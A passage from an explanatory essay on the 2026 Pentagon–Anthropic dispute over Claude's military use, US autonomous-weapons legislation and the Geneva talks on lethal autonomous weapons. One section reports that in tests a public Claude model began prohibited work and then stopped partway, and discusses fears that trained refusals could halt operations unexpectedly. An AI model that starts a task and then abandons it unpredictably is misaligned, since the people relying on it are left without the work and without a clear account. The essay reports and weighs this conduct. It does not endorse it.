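Hegseth had also designated the company under a different law. Anthropic challenged that designation in Washington, where an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 on 25 September, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that this law does not require a bad motive, because the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in military work, but the rest of the government can still use it. Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full appeals court, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds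 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Contract terms and refusals by the model

Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, which bind the customer, not the software. If an officer breaks the contract by asking Claude to choose targets, Claude may well do it, and Anthropic's remedy is to sue or end the contract. But the officer can read the terms in advance and use something else for that job.

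A model can refuse a task at the moment of use, whatever the contract permits, and refusals are much harder to predict. In the Vals tests, the public version of Claude Opus 5.5 helped with work that Anthropic prohibits and then stopped partway through, which should bother both sides. The versions that governments use may behave differently.

The appeals court treated the two kinds of limit as connected. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use the model's design to block tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Lin found that the government had never explained the "inferential leap" from a company that insists on usage limits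 to one that would sabotage its own product.

Lin seems right about sabotage, because a company that argues openly for a limit has little reason to hide it in the software. But the appeals court identified a real problem, because a trained refusal can interrupt an operation even if nobody meant it to, and no contract can guarantee that it won't. The sensible precaution is to test the model on the tasks it will perform, as Directive 3000.09 already requires for weapons.

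A company might also switch a model off remotely or change it after delivery. In June, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* linked this requirement to the dispute with Anthropic. The requirement would stop a supplier from withdrawing a model during a war, but it wouldn't remove a refusal that engineers had trained into the model before delivery.

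Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it shared Anthropic's red lines. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, quotes the reported wording, under which the Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This may forbid very little, because the directive requires human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service says does not mean manual control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

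### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders answer to elected leaders and to the law, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer would need to know whose software was in which system before giving an order. Soldiers could die because of a contract clause that no voter had approved. The designation also kept contractors from building Claude into the systems they sell to the military, which buying from a competitor would not have done.

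Anthropic's best argument is that it knows what its product can do and does not yet consider AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A company that refuses to sell its cargo parachutes for people to use is not giving orders to the air force. Such warnings also affect who is to blame later. The *Boyle* decision protects a contractor from lawsuits over a design only if it disclosed the dangers it knew about. If the Pentagon overrides a warning and the weapon kills people in a clinic, officials can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths.

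Dorsey and her colleagues are dissatisfied with both sides. The Pentagon reviews the legality of its own weapons, so "any lawful use" can mean any use that its lawyers approve. But they don't want companies to set the standard either, and they point out that the case against unreliable weapons gets weaker as the technology improves. This criticism is fair if the objection to autonomous weapons is that no machine should decide to kill. But if the objection is that current models mistake medics for soldiers, the limit should lapse once they stop doing so.

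The Pentagon seems right that a supplier should not make the final decision on how a country fights. Dorsey and colleagues also seem right that the Pentagon should not be the only judge of its own conduct. Congress is the obvious body to decide. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make that standard more specific (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

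A munition whose communications are jammed might satisfy the rule about stopping only if it could call off its own attack. The records would help investigators find out who knew what if the munition transmitted them before it exploded. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate's rules would become law.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians and soldiers indiscriminately. In 2013 its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began the next year. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

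The convention has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none objected would be about 28%. Consensus has the advantage that the countries that build these weapons support whatever passes, but it also lets them easily remove anything that would constrain them.

Campaigners usually demand "meaningful human control", roughly meaning that a person must understand what the weapon will do, know enough about where it will do it, and be able to intervene. The United States prefers the term "judgement". A person can have either without the other. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had control because it could have held fire, but it had too little time and information to exercise much judgement. A commander who studies an area carefully and then launches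 a munition beyond radio range has exercised judgement but no longer has control, and may be unable to save people in a clinic that moved in too recently for the commander to know about it.

The Red Cross wants specific limits as well as a general standard. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) called for bans on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and on those that target people, and for a rule that the rest may attack only objects that are military by nature. These limits address judgments that machines cannot make. Banning attacks on people removes the need to judge whether a soldier is surrendering, and allowing attacks only on military objects removes the need to judge who is driving a utility truck. The launcher would still be a permitted target, so the people in the clinic would depend on the ICRC's further proposal to keep such weapons away from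 civilians.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September

From 2024 to 2026 the experts held 30 days of formal meetings. Their mandate was to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) records that the negotiations ran into the night.

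The December 2025 draft of the elements, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), begins by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A system like Maven would fall outside this description because people approve its targets, so rules based on the description would not have applied to the Minab strike.

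The experts' chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements for diplomats a few days after the vote. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of his remarks. The elements affirm that the laws of war apply to these weapons. They require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specify how people exercise both. They also require measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

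How much that principle requires depends on what counts as an effect. A user of the launcher-hunting munition can easily understand that it will destroy any launcher it finds. If the effects also include what happens to people nearby, the user must know every place where a launcher might park. The narrower reading, which counts only the launcher's destruction, favours simple machines that follow orders literally, while the broader one would keep them out of most towns.

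In den Bosch did not mention limits on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, although such limits would do the most to make its effects predictable. He did say the elements include measures on responsibility and accountability. According to ThePrint, he described a disagreement about these measures in March. The laws of war place duties on states and people, not on machines, and some states believe new rules must close the resulting gaps.

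The text was weakened somewhat at the end. The July draft would have prohibited using these weapons where nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep that prohibition, along with requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked them to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. A revised draft followed on 3 September, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

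States also disagree about what the remaining wording means. In a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant control of a weapon. The delegate also said the elements should not become the basis of a binding treaty. If other governments read the elements the same way, they could endorse them without changing anything their armies do.

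### Why states want or oppose a treaty

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. He argued that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that people must control them but thinks each state should decide how. One government could then require a supervisor with a stop button, while another could count a general's approval of the software two years earlier as control.

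The United States also says the technology could spare civilians, because automated systems can identify and hit military targets more accurately. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials add that they may have to build such weapons if their competitors do. The accuracy argument is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, since it is hard to see who would benefit if ships lost their defensive guns, but it is a weaker reason to oppose all binding rules. A treaty could permit weapons that spare civilians and require states to show that the weapons do so.

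Supporters of a treaty want one standard for everyone. Austria warned that differing national interpretations would undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disputes. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The coalition joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate. They argued that armies will be much less willing to give up these weapons once they rely on them.

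Campaigners have a harder time explaining how anyone would verify compliance. Only Azov's own policy keeps a person in charge of its long-range drones, so an inspector who examined one could not tell how the unit would use it tomorrow. Rules about targets are easier to check, which gives the Red Cross proposal a practical advantage over a general demand for human control. The code of the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so investigators could read what it was able to attack. If a treaty banned weapons that target people, a target list that included people would be evidence of a violation, though armies would presumably start encrypting their lists.

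### Two more years

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee decides by majority vote, but its resolutions are not binding.

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reported. The instrument could become a binding protocol, but the members did not commit to one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating one immediately.

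The new mandate now lets the experts write an agreement instead of a list of its possible contents. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and Russia and Turkey have said they see no need for binding rules. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines. Russia says moving the talks would be counterproductive, and the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons could refuse to sign.
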